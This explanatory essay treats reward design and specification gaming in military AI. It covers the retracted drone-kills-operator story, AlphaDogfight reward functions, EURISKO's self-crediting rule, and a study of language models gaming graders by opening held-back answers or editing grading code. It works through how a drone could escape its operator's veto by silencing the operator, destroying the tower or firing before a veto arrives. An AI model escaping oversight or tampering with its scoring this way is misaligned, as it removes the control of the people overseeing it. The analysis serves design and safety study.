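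The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* noted that the Air Force's headquarters press office might not know about an obscure virtual test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton worked. For *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force may have run or trace the thought experiment to anyone outside the service. But Hamilton was the only source for the claim and he withdrew it, so there is no good reason to count it as evidence of what a drone has done.

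### Checking the reasoning

The reasoning can be right even though nobody ran the test. Hamilton gave no figures, so this example assumes that a destroyed missile site earns 10 points, a vetoed strike earns nothing, and the operator vetoes 40% of strikes. A drone that obeys averages 6 points a site, compared with 10 for a drone that nobody can veto. Getting rid of the veto therefore gains an average of 4 points for each remaining site, and the score gives no value to the operator's life.

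Deducting points for killing the operator protects the operator only if the penalty is larger than the drone's gain from removing the veto. With 20 sites to come, that gain is 80 points, so a penalty of 100 is enough, but with 200 sites it is 800 points and the same penalty is far too small. If the sites never run out and the discount factor is γ, the gain is 4/(1 − γ), or 40 points when γ is 0.9 and 400 when it is 0.99. A designer who raises γ for a good reason, perhaps so that the drone saves missiles for later, could make a penalty inadequate without changing it.

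The penalty also covers only one way of escaping the veto. The drone would gain the same 4 points a site, without a penalty, by destroying the tower, flying behind a ridge where the radio doesn't reach, or firing before the operator has had time to answer. A learning system would probably find the last two, which are much less dramatic, much sooner than it found the first.

For Hamilton's conclusion to hold, however, the drone needs the ability to attack its operator as well as an incentive. In a simulator, somebody must have programmed an operator whom the drone can hit, and made the vetoes stop when it does. A team teaching a drone to find missile sites has little reason to do either. The War Zone also asked how a drone that needs human approval for every lethal strike could fire on its operator at all. If the weapon stays locked until approval arrives, a drone whose operator is dead can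 score no more points. The story works only if the drone can fire without approval and treats the absence of a veto as permission.

The system must also be able to learn or predict what attacking the operator will achieve. An agent that learns by trial and error would have to hit the operator more or less by accident during training, and then score higher often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. If the simulated mission ends when the operator dies, the agent can earn no more points, so training will discourage the attack. A system that plans ahead could choose the attack without having tried it, but only if its model of the world includes the fact that the operator sends the veto by radio.

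Hamilton's remark that the system "started realising" what was happening suggests this kind of foresight. Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, was sceptical of that part. He said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023) that surprises from reinforcement learning rarely involve an agent with some higher understanding turning on its controller. More often, the agent takes its directions literally or finds a way to exploit the reward. His example was a program that paused Tetris just before the last brick fell, so it never lost.

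Finally, a vetoed strike must score nothing, as in the figures above. One fix is to give the drone 10 points for obeying a veto as well. An obedient drone then earns 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 points a site, the same as it would with no operator. Attacking the operator gains nothing, and is slightly worse than obeying if it uses up a missile or flying time.

| Scoring rule | If the operator is silent | Average per site, obeying | Average per site, operator silenced |
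|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for any destroyed site | Drone may fire | 6 | 10 |
| 10 for any destroyed site | Weapon stays locked | 6 | 0 |
| 10 for a destroyed site or an obeyed veto | Drone may fire | 10 | 10 |
| 10 for an approved strike only | Drone may fire | 6 | 0 |

Rewarding the drone for obeying vetoes is a problem because vetoes are easy to get. Suppose the drone needs half an hour to find and destroy a real missile site, but only one minute to point its camera at an ambulance and ask permission to fire. It would earn about 20 points an hour by destroying missile sites and 600 by asking to bomb ambulances. The operator would spend that hour refusing requests and might eventually approve a strike by mistake. Rewarding only vetoes at genuine missile sites would prevent this, but something other than the drone would then have to identify which sites are genuine.

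A smaller reward for obeying vetoes doesn't solve the problem either. At 5 points per obeyed veto, obedience is worth 8 points a site, so the drone still gains 2 points a site by silencing the operator, and the ambulances still earn it 300 points an hour. Giving points only for approved strikes, as in the last row, avoids both faults, but it rewards the drone for getting more approvals, for instance by choosing a camera angle that leaves out the clinic next door.

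Colijn and Podar claim more generally that an autonomous weapon may resist any attempt to stop it. In their example, commanders try to recall a unit whose objective is to "defend at all costs", but it keeps fighting. Here too, if the recall order is just one more input to the policy, the score determines whether the unit obeys. If the order cuts the weapon's power, the score matters only if the unit can interfere with the switch.

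Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the events could not have happened as Hamilton described them. He and Hamilton are both partly right. A busy engineer might well write a scoring rule that creates the incentive Hamilton described, but a drone would act on it by killing someone only if the engineer also used an odd simulator and a reckless firing rule.

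Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, sees something promising in the fictional drone as well as a clear failure. He compares its behaviour with two proposed benchmarks for autonomous weapons, one of them "disciplined initiative", because the drone found a new way to complete its mission. This seems too generous, because initiative in the Army's sense serves the commander's intent when orders no longer fit the situation, and here the operator was present and had just said no.

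### The tanks and the weather

Students have heard an older story for decades as a warning about neural networks. In the usual version, the U.S. Army trains a network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs of woodland. It classifies every photograph correctly, even those held back from training, but does no better than chance on a new set. Someone then notices that the original photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

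*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website gwern.net, collects versions of the story, which differ in most details. Some put the tanks in sunshine instead. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed two rolls of film that a laboratory had developed differently. In a 2002 university lecture, the network controls unmanned tanks that start firing wildly on hazy days in the Gulf War. One man remembers hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984.

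None of the versions can be traced to a record of the experiment. The earliest printed version in the collection is in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which calls the story a "legend" and gives no source. Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* that Hubert Dreyfus told it again in a book that year without calling it a legend.

The most likely origin of the story is a question from the audience at a talk. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in a 2013 email that about half a century earlier he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a network that could detect tanks in pictures. He suggested there that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he didn't claim that anyone had checked. The essay connects this with a real project from the early 1960s, in which Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs.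 Their image processing removed overall brightness, so their system could hardly have made the mistake in the story. Kanal remembered it working well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would also have kept him from answering any rumours. The two accounts fit together, but the link between them is circumstantial, because nothing shows that Fredkin was at a talk by Kanal or Randall.

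The mistake does happen, though. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had students photograph 54 kinds of insect in alcohol, one kind at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the classifier learned to identify the insects by the bubbles. In a less extreme case, Torralba and Efros in 2011 tested a car detector on a different collection of photographs from the one it was trained on. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%, a serious loss, though the detector was still far from useless. An army should expect this kind of decline when it moves a detector to a new country.

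The tank story and the drone story describe different faults, though people often tell them to make the same point. The tank network, like the search drone that flew to farmhouses, had a sound objective but learned the wrong rule, and more varied photographs would fix it. More photographs wouldn't fix Hamilton's drone, which identified the missile sites correctly but had a bad scoring rule.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* treats bad reward functions as a greater danger than biased data, partly because biased data tends to get corrected as a system's errors in use become new training examples. That is reasonable for an app that sorts photographs, where users complain about mistakes, but much less reassuring for a weapon. People may die before each error is corrected, and an army that bombs the wrong building may never find out that it did.

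### The system that attacks loud noises

Colijn and Podar's 2025 white paper includes an invented case that is closer to Hamilton's. Commanders want fewer enemy fighters in an area, so they tell a system to minimise detected gunfire. The system begins to attack construction sites and firework displays.

Colijn and Podar call this reward hacking, although it could at first look like a perception error, since fireworks are not gunfire. The objective refers to "detected" gunfire. If that means whatever the microphones register as gunfire, false alarms count too, and bombing the fireworks improves the score. Suppose a construction site sets off the detector 30 times a day, and the explosions from one air strike on it set off the detector 10 times. The strike would reduce the total count within a day, and there would be 30 fewer detections on every day that follows.

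Bombing builders is still a poor way to raise this score. A system that could switch off or destroy the microphones would bring the count to zero immediately, with the enemy still in place, so the scenario doesn't predict what a capable system would do with this objective. The count could also fall because the enemy held fire for a week or laid mines instead. The scenario is useful because it prompts designers to list the other sounds that set off the detector and the ways it could go quiet without the enemy being defeated.

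### Design aids and scare stories

The best argument for Hamilton's story is that it prompts the same kind of list. A team can ask in an afternoon what a drone does when the radio fails, whether a refusal lowers its score, and whether the simulator contains any friendly forces. The team could then add an operator and a tower to the simulator, train the drone on the suspect score and see what happens. Scharre called the story a good thought experiment because he wants people in the military to try to anticipate what might go wrong. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop she was glad that people like Hamilton worry about such cases.

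Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official responsible for policy on autonomous weapons, told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment should increase confidence in the department's ability to build safe systems. Hamilton said the story came from outside the military, so it is weak support for that conclusion.

Critics complain that the public remembers such stories as real events. Shanahan thought the retractions came quickly but the damage was done, because people who already distrusted the military took the story as confirmation. Undark's *The military's big bet on artificial intelligence* attributes part of the story's success to growing public concern about runaway AI. Eddins, in *At Altitude*, an Air Force introduction to a later interview with Hamilton, blames popular media for the idea of machines that develop feelings and turn violently on their makers. The drone story fits that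 idea well, although the drone in it attacks its operator to raise its score and doesn't need feelings to do so.

The story also confused the argument about regulation. Wood quotes critics who still said, after the correction, that the case showed an urgent need for law to ensure meaningful human control. But the drone in the story was already under human control, with an operator who could veto every strike. If the story supports any rule, it is a rule about how the veto works, such as requiring a weapon to stay locked when the link to the operator fails.

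A discredited story can also mislead in the opposite direction, if people conclude that the problem it illustrated was imaginary too. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* objects to the tank story on similar grounds, because the story makes neural networks look like toys whose failures are amusing and easy to spot. The essay recommends using real cases instead, which is good advice where they exist. Dietterich's insects, for example, can replace the tanks with no loss. The advice is harder to follow for weapons, because the people who have the records seldom publish them.

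Wood fears that public outrage will make those people even less willing to talk. He recalls six F-22 fighters that lost navigation and some communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007. Engineers quickly fixed the fault. He suggests that a manufacturer that knew about such a fault and feared bad publicity could have kept its aircraft away from the date line until a war sent them across it.

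## Simulated combat

Simulators give better evidence than stories because researchers can train an agent on a written objective and record what it does. The main military example is the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether software could learn to dogfight. Eight teams each wrote an agent to fly a simulated F-16 fighter against another at close range. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the perspective of its organisers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second, and includes its reward functions in full. Readers can therefore compare the contest's scoring, the agent's reward functions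 and how the aircraft flew.

### How the contest kept score

The simulated aircraft fired no bullets. An agent did damage whenever it held its opponent inside a narrow cone projecting from its own nose, at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

An opponent in the cone lost 0.2 units of health per second at a range of 2,500 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 feet, 1.0 at 500 feet, and none at closer range. An aircraft lost the fight when its health ran out or it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

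This score was already a proxy for success in air combat. Unlike the cone, a real gun runs out of ammunition, and its bullets take time to arrive. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, the cone also meant the teams didn't have to teach an agent when to fire. The rules that Pope and colleagues describe include no penalty for a collision or for flying through an enemy's wreckage.

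The formula strongly favours getting close. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other, closing at 1,250 feet per second (about 850 miles an hour), and each keeps the other in its cone. They go from 3,000 feet apart to 500 in two seconds, and each loses 1 unit of health. An agent that stopped shooting once the range fell to 2,000 feet would do 0.16 units of damage. The last 300 feet, from 800 to 500, take about a quarter of a second and account for 23% of the damage.

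### Why Lockheed added rewards of its own

The cone reached only about 1 degree to each side of the nose. An aircraft pointing in a random direction would catch an opponent in it about once in 13,000 tries, even with the opponent in range. An untrained agent therefore almost never scores, so training has little to reinforce. Discounting adds to the difficulty. Lockheed's agent set its controls 50 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99, so if the discount applies at every step, a reward five seconds away counts for 8% of its value.

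Lockheed used reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards so that an agent can learn a task whose final reward is rare. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping is "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended". Shaping can also keep an agent from finding the best policy, because the developer has prescribed part of the solution. One form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but Lockheed didn't use it. APL trained its best agents mainly by playing them against earlier copies of themselves on gradually harder tasks. It says a well-designed sequence of tasks can make shaping unnecessary.

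Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, consisted of three separately trained flying policies and a trained selector policy that chose among them ten times a second. The team built the reward for each from the following terms.

| Term | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Tail angle | Deducts more the further the agent is from a position directly behind the opponent |
| Nose angle | Deducts more the further the agent's nose points away from the opponent |
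| Relative position | Adds most for being behind the opponent and pointing at it, and deducts for letting the opponent do the same |
| Closing speed | Adds for approaching the opponent from behind, and less at short range |
| Hitting | Adds while the agent has the opponent in its sights |
| Being hit | Deducts while the opponent has the agent in its sights |
| Ground | Deducts up to 4 points near the minimum altitude, starting at roughly 1,300 feet |
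| Too close | Deducts for crowding the opponent from behind, which risks flying past it |

Only the hitting, being-hit and ground terms correspond to the contest's rules. The others are based on pilots' knowledge of how to get into a position to shoot. The team adjusted the rewards using feedback from experts, including a former pilot, who watched recordings of a few fights.

### From a missing term to a head-on attack

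The first flying policy, Control Zone, is named after the region behind an aircraft where a pursuer can counter anything the aircraft does. Its reward includes the relative-position term, so it learned to get behind the opponent. Lockheed replaced relative position with nose angle in the rewards of the other two policies, the "shooters". Nose angle is the same whether the agent points at the opponent from behind, from the side or from the front, so the shooters learned to attack from every direction, including head on.

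The published formulas show how strong the incentive was. The table gives the reward at a single moment, with the aircraft 2,000 feet apart and well above the ground. It leaves out the terms for closing speed and for being too close, which only the Control Zone policy has.

| Situation | Control Zone | Conservative shooter |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, aiming at it | 4 | 3 |
| Beside the opponent, aiming at it | 3 | 3 |
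| Side by side, neither aiming | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| Head on, each aiming at the other | −1 | 0 |
| Opponent behind and aiming, agent facing away | −4 | −4 |

If two aircraft flying side by side turn to face each other, the Control Zone policy's reward falls from −0.25 to −1, while the shooter's rises from −0.73 to 0. A shooter already beside its opponent gains nothing by moving behind it, unless the opponent is about to turn and shoot back.

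Lockheed wanted policies that took such shots, so the head-on attacks are not specification gaming. They do show how directly a single term can determine a tactic. A team that wanted a cautious escort aircraft, but left out relative position because nose angle seemed to cover it, would unintentionally get the same attacks.

The two shooters differed less from each other. The aggressive shooter earned more for hits at shorter range, down to about 1,000 feet, and learned to take damaging shots that left it open to a counterattack. The conservative shooter earned the same reward for a hit across most ranges and tended to hold a position from which it could keep scoring, even if it scored little.

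### Thirteen versions of one agent

Pope and colleagues also list 13 versions of the complete agent and the reward used to train each selector. Every version fought 300 matches, 100 against each of three earlier Lockheed agents. The margin is wins minus losses.

| Version | Selector's reward | Margin | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tail angle, hits, ground | 52 | Starting point, with two flying policies |
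| 2 to 5 | Same | 56, 63, 67, 77 | Different flying policies and training times |
| 6 | Same | 95 | Random variation in starting positions; aggressive shooter replaced conservative one |
| 7 | Nose angle, hits, ground | 111 | Selector could now use both shooters |
| 8 | Same | 98 | Selector worked with truncated numbers |
| 9a, 9b | Same | 116, 134 | All policies used truncated numbers; 9b trained a day longer |
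| 10 | Hits only | 91 | Control Zone policy trained a week longer |
| 11a, 11b | Nose angle, hits, ground | 119, 126 | New mix of starting positions; 11b trained a day longer |

("Hits" here covers both hitting and being hit.)

The margin rose by 16 at version 7, which introduced a better reward but also gave the selector a third policy to choose from, so the improvement may not be due to the reward alone. The margin had already risen from 52 to 95 while the reward stayed the same, and one more day of training, between 9a and 9b, added 18. If the matches were independent, chance alone would typically move a margin by about 14 in either direction.

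Version 10's reward came closest to the contest's own scoring, but its margin was the lowest since version 5. It lost 59 matches, about as many as version 9b's 57, but won only 150 to 9b's 191, so many more of its matches ended in draws. This would be expected if the agent defended itself as well as before but found fewer chances to shoot. Version 11b went back to the earlier reward terms and recovered most of the margin, though with different starting positions.

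In theory, maximising the true reward can't be worse than maximising a proxy for it. But this applies to the best possible policy, and a real team gets whatever policy its training finds in the time available. Removing the helpful but inexact terms may therefore have made the objective more faithful but the agent worse, so designers can't assume that removing every proxy is safe.

Lockheed entered version 9b because it had the highest margin of the 13 versions. Luck affected the scores so much that the highest of 13 margins probably overstated how good the agent was. All three test opponents were also Lockheed's own agents, though the team had picked them because they resembled earlier versions of its rivals' agents.

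### How Lockheed gave away near victories

In the knockout rounds of August 2020, PHANG-MAN beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, then lost the final to Heron Systems, a small company, by 16 kills to 4. Pope and colleagues examined their agent's defeat in a supplement to their paper. PHANG-MAN had scored 7% more shots than Heron's agent, but from further away, so its shots did less damage on average. Inside about 800 feet, it tended to break off its attack and manoeuvre for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept attacking. Many fights ended with Heron's aircraft almost out of health.

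Lockheed suspects that its agent gave up shots because of how it was trained. Training fights had often ended within moments of the first shot, which gave the shooters little practice, so the team gave both aircraft ten times the normal health. In those longer fights it made sense to give up a shot for a better position later, but in the contest there was often no later chance. The agent also had no information about its opponent's health, and no reward term encouraged it to finish off a weak one. The team concluded that it had "inadvertently trained our agent to allow giving away near victories".

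The formulas suggest a further cause that isn't in the supplement. The contest's damage rate kept rising as the distance closed to 500 feet, but Lockheed's reward for hitting faded out at around 1,000 feet, while the penalty for being hit stayed almost at full strength. The table applies to the selector and the conservative shooter.

| Distance | Contest damage per second | Reward for hitting, share of maximum | Penalty for being hit, share of maximum |
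|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 feet | 0.20 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 feet | 0.80 | 50% | 100% |
| 800 feet | 0.88 | 2% | 100% |
| 500 feet | 1.00 | 0% | 95% |

Under the contest's rules, the two aircraft did each other equal damage when nose to nose at 800 feet. The selector's reward gave about 0.1 points for hitting and deducted 5 for being hit in the same exchange. Breaking off therefore scored higher, and PHANG-MAN appears to have broken off at about that distance. By the rough test for classifying failures, this was a wrong objective, because the behaviour scored well on the reward but poorly served Lockheed's goal of winning.

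This reading depends on the printed formulas matching the code, and at least two of them contain errors. As printed, the term for being hit has two minus signs that cancel out, so it would reward the agent for being shot, and the term for being too close would penalise it for staying away. The agent's play suggests that the code had the right signs, but such errors are easy to make, and in a training script the agent would learn the opposite of what the designer intended.

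Benjamin Bell, who led the development of Heron's agent, gave Aviation Week another explanation. His agent set its controls about ten times a second, which made it fly smoothly, whereas many rivals seemed to set theirs 50 times a second. When the two aircraft pointed at each other, Lockheed's aim kept slipping out of the cone for fractions of a second, and Heron built up its lead in those moments. All of these causes could have contributed, and measuring how much each did would require retraining the agent with one change at a time.

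### Heron's head-on attacks

Heron's agent, Falco, turned towards its opponent at the start of each fight and flew straight at it. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, Falco veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. It destroyed other programs' aircraft 213 times and lost its own 16 times. It then beat an experienced F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, 5–0, and he never fired a shot.

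Aviation Week reports that Heron trained Falco in billions of simulated dogfights over about five weeks, against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, controls and network designs. In earlier rounds Heron's agents had hit the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive situations, so the team set out to eliminate that fault before the final. In the fifth fight Banger tried to exploit the fault by leading Falco down towards the limit, but Falco stayed above it and won.

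U.S. training rules don't let pilots pass within 500 feet of each other or take gunshots at an angle of more than 135 degrees, which excludes head-on shots. Both aircraft routinely broke these limits in the final, but Banger said that years of following them had made him uncomfortable with such attacks, and that the AI could exploit this. The rules exist partly to prevent training accidents, so they arguably hold pilots back in a real war. But the 500-foot limit is also useful in combat, because an aircraft that destroys an enemy at very short range may suck the debris into its engine.

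The contest did not reward flying within 100 feet of an opponent, because shots from closer than 500 feet did no damage. But the scoring gave an agent a reason to hold its course and shoot until it reached 500 feet, and no reason to turn away earlier. At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, an aircraft covers the remaining distance in 0.4 seconds, so an agent that shoots until the last scoring moment can hardly avoid passing close to its opponent.

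One argument that the manoeuvre was a sound new tactic is that Falco beat seven other programs, several of which also used aggressive tactics, and usually survived. Banger said that in combat against a single enemy he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot. GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute that entered a rival agent, also judged the manoeuvre favourably, writing that it showed the AI's nuanced abilities and how the AI had learned on its own.

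The programme's manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, was more careful, although he was responsible for the contest and co-wrote the Lockheed paper. According to Verdict, he told reporters that the result did not rule out that the AI was "latching onto some weird digital artefact" nobody had considered, and that there had been some peculiar behaviours in the fights. He also complained more generally that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed", as quoted by The Next Web.

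Several features of the simulation may be such artefacts. The simulator gave the agent the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft, which made its fine aim possible. The cone did damage instantly, whereas a pilot firing a real gun must aim where the target will be when the bullets arrive. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the forces of a hard turn, which if anything helped him.

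*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, argues that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. Its example of a breakthrough is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move shocked players so much that some suspected the operator had made a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. A surprising move that wins at Go is a good move, because the aim is only to win under the rules of the game. The rules of AlphaDogfight stood in for real air combat, so a surprising tactic that won under them could be either a breakthrough or an exploit.

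How good the tactic would be in war also depends on what an aircraft is worth. If debris had destroyed Falco in a tenth of its 213 kills, its losses would have risen from 16 to about 37. If debris had destroyed it in half of them, it would have lost about 123 aircraft. Both figures probably overstate the damage, because they treat every kill as a close one. A commander with cheap drones might accept even the second ratio, which no commander would accept with a pilot in every cockpit. Heron's agent could not learn this difference from the contest's score.

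### Fleets, war games and missions

In a much older case, a program called EURISKO won the 1981 national championship of Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players design fleets on a budget of one trillion credits. Douglas Lenat, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote the program, had never played the game before the tournament. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how the program simulated some 10,000 battles, changed its fleet after each one and turned the lessons into rules of thumb.

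Most human players built about 20 agile ships with light armour and one enormous gun each. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In its first battle, it lost 50 ships and destroyed 19 of its opponent's 20. The fleet also included a tiny unarmed vessel that hardly anything could hit, so the fleet could avoid total defeat even if the enemy destroyed every other ship. The idea came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round.

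The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the changes only about a week beforehand, but EURISKO won again. Accounts of the second win mention a ship that sank itself when damaged, because a crippled ship would have made the whole fleet less agile. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won a third time, and he withdrew.

The result matched the intent of Lenat, who wanted to win, but not that of the game's designers, who wanted something that resembled a battle between starships. Their rules gave no value to the crew of a ship that sinks itself. Lenat also deserves much of the credit, because every morning he read the night's results, encouraged promising ideas and weeded out mistakes. He put the split at 60% for himself and 40% for the program.

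EURISKO produced a clearer case of specification gaming in how it scored its own ideas. The program gave each idea a number called Worth and raised it when the idea proved useful. Lenat once noticed that the Worth of a newly created rule kept rising, although the rule did nothing useful. The rule searched for the ideas with the highest Worth and listed itself as their creator. In *EURISKO*, Lenat counts fleet design as only one of eight subjects the program explored. He also reports that the program caused bugs whenever it altered the code that controlled its own work.

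Researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to planning whole air missions. Pope and colleagues cite a 2020 RAND study by Zhang and colleagues that tested several learning algorithms in AFSIM, a military simulation program, and found that agents could learn to cooperate. They mention the study only for its method, so the citation doesn't show how often such planners exploit their scoring.

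Mission planning offers more room than a dogfight for the score to diverge from the designer's intent, because a mission has more parts to score. In a hypothetical example, a planner controls four drones and earns 100 points for destroying a radar, plus 5 for each drone still flying when the simulation ends. To save computing time, the programmer ends the simulation at the moment of the strike. One plan attacks early, destroys the radar 80% of the time and leaves the drones enough fuel to get home. Another waits for a clearer view and succeeds 95% of the time, but every drone runs out of fuel and crashes on the way back. The second plan scores higher because it destroys the radar more often and the simulation ends before the drones crash.

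| Plan | Score if the simulation stops at the strike | Score if it runs until landing |
|---|---|---|
| Attack early | 80 + 20 = 100 | 80 + 20 = 100 |
| Wait for a clearer view | 95 + 20 = 115 | 95 + 0 = 95 |

The reward is the same in both columns. The second plan wins only because of when the programmer ended the simulation, which few people would think to check when reviewing an objective.

### From the simulator to real aircraft

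Javorsek told Fortune (2020) that pilots never trust anything that exists "in simulation and modeling alone", and DARPA had always planned to move on to real aircraft. In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, on 12 test flights in California. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the agents manoeuvred against simulated opponents while staying inside real airspace boundaries. In a comment published by DARPA (2023), the team said there had been no major problems but some differences from the simulation results.

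The X-62A then flew mock dogfights against a piloted F-16 in 2023. DARPA's programme page, *ACE*, calls these the first such tests in the air. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says the teams made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, coming as close as 2,000 feet. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force flew in the X-62A, according to Johns Hopkins APL.

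These flights showed that AI agents can safely fly a fighter through violent manoeuvres, but they did not test Heron's tactic. An aircraft that breaks off a head-on pass at 2,000 feet scores about a sixth of the damage available under the contest's formula and avoids the debris. Nobody is going to test the last 500 feet of a head-on pass against a human pilot in peacetime.

More recent flights have addressed the problem of perfect information. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target over eight flights of the X-62A, and DefenseScoop (2026) dates one of the missions to April. The agent used data from an infrared sensor, which makes the task more realistic, although the figures come from the company that sells the technology. Army Recognition describes tests of Lockheed's missile-evasion software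 on the same aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was also flying one of a group of converted F-16s in Florida, which should allow more testing than a single aircraft can.

Tiny numerical differences can change who wins a simulated fight. When Lockheed moved its agent to a different type of graphics processor, the same network with the same inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million, far less than the errors introduced by real sensors and real air. These differences added up over 50 decisions a second, and some wins became losses. In response, the team cut off the extra decimal places, which is why the numbers in versions 8 and 9 are truncated.

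Lockheed planned to use varied simulators and incomplete information in later training, and the same approach could help settle the argument about Heron. A team could add bullet flight time, sensor errors and dangerous debris to the simulator, one at a time, and retrain the agent after each change. If the agent still attacked head-on, the tactic would look much sounder. If it stopped doing so when the team added debris, the original contest had been rewarding attacks that only made sense because the simulator left debris out.

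An exploit found in simulation is strong evidence of a flaw in the objective, because the designer can watch and measure how the agent scores. Finding no exploits is much weaker evidence that the objective is sound, since a simulation can miss events its rules don't score. AlphaDogfight ran billions of training fights but could not have revealed an aircraft brought down by debris, because the contest's rules had no way of scoring one.

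## Language models in war games and targeting tests

Lockheed's dogfighting agent was trained with rewards that its makers wrote for air combat and later published. Developers of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, choose training objectives for other purposes and mostly keep them private. They train a model to predict text and then to produce answers that graders rate highly. The user types in a military mission after this training.

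### Three objectives in one model

The first objective is an ordinary loss function. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here w_t is the t-th of T tokens in the training text, and p_θ is the probability that the model gave to that token after reading the ones before it. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the words that came next. It doesn't depend on whether those words were true or whether the decision they describe was wise. A model with only this training continues a briefing on a border crisis the way similar passages in its training text tend to continue, and that text includes thrillers and game manuals as well as histories. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but crises that escalate make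 more exciting novels, so nuclear escalation may well be much more common in print than in history. This is a guess, because the leading developers don't publish their training text.

Developers then adjust the model with feedback on whole answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. As Wang and colleagues describe, it usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which links the rewards of two answers, r_A and r_B, to the chance that a person prefers A:

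$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A's reward is 1 point higher, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Training then pushes the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π_ref is the copy from before this stage. D_KL measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old one's, and β sets the price of moving.

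Suppose an officer asks whether a blurred shape is a launcher. The old model answers "the picture is too poor to tell" 80% of the time, which is correct, and "yes, a launcher" the other 20%. The graders can't check either answer, and they prefer the confident one in 73% of comparisons. The best policy under the formula multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 1, the new model gives the confident answer 40% of the time. With β at 0.2, it does so 97% of the time, so the graders' mild preference almost eliminates the correct answer.

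Wang and colleagues list an authoritative tone among the features that training can exploit in this way. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on AI targeting and the laws of war, feedback also varies widely with the graders' backgrounds. A developer can use another AI model as the grader, which is cheaper, but the trained model then learns to satisfy that grader, including its blind spots. For mathematics and code, developers often use a program that checks the final answer. Flattery doesn't affect the result, but the program doesn't check how the model reached its answer. If it rewards a model for picking the right building out of four, a lucky guess with an invented explanation gets the same reward as an answer based on careful study of the photographs.

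The mission in the prompt is an instruction, not an objective in the same sense, because obeying it neither raises a score nor changes the model's parameters. The model responds to "mark the military targets" in whatever way its earlier training made likely for instructions of that kind, so incidental wording can change the answer. A request for three targets implies that there are three to find, and calling the scene a video game implies that nobody can die. The developer's rules also matter. Anthropic, for instance, publishes a "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave, so a commander's order may conflict with training that favours refusing it.

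### Models that game their scorers

Current models exploit scores when they can see them. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 models from ten developers a set of 38 research tasks, each with a target score. A model had one session per task, limited to 40 steps or an hour, and the instructions neither suggested nor forbade cheating. An evaluator then reviewed the full record of each session, helped by automatic checks for actions such as opening a file of held-back answers or changing the grading program.

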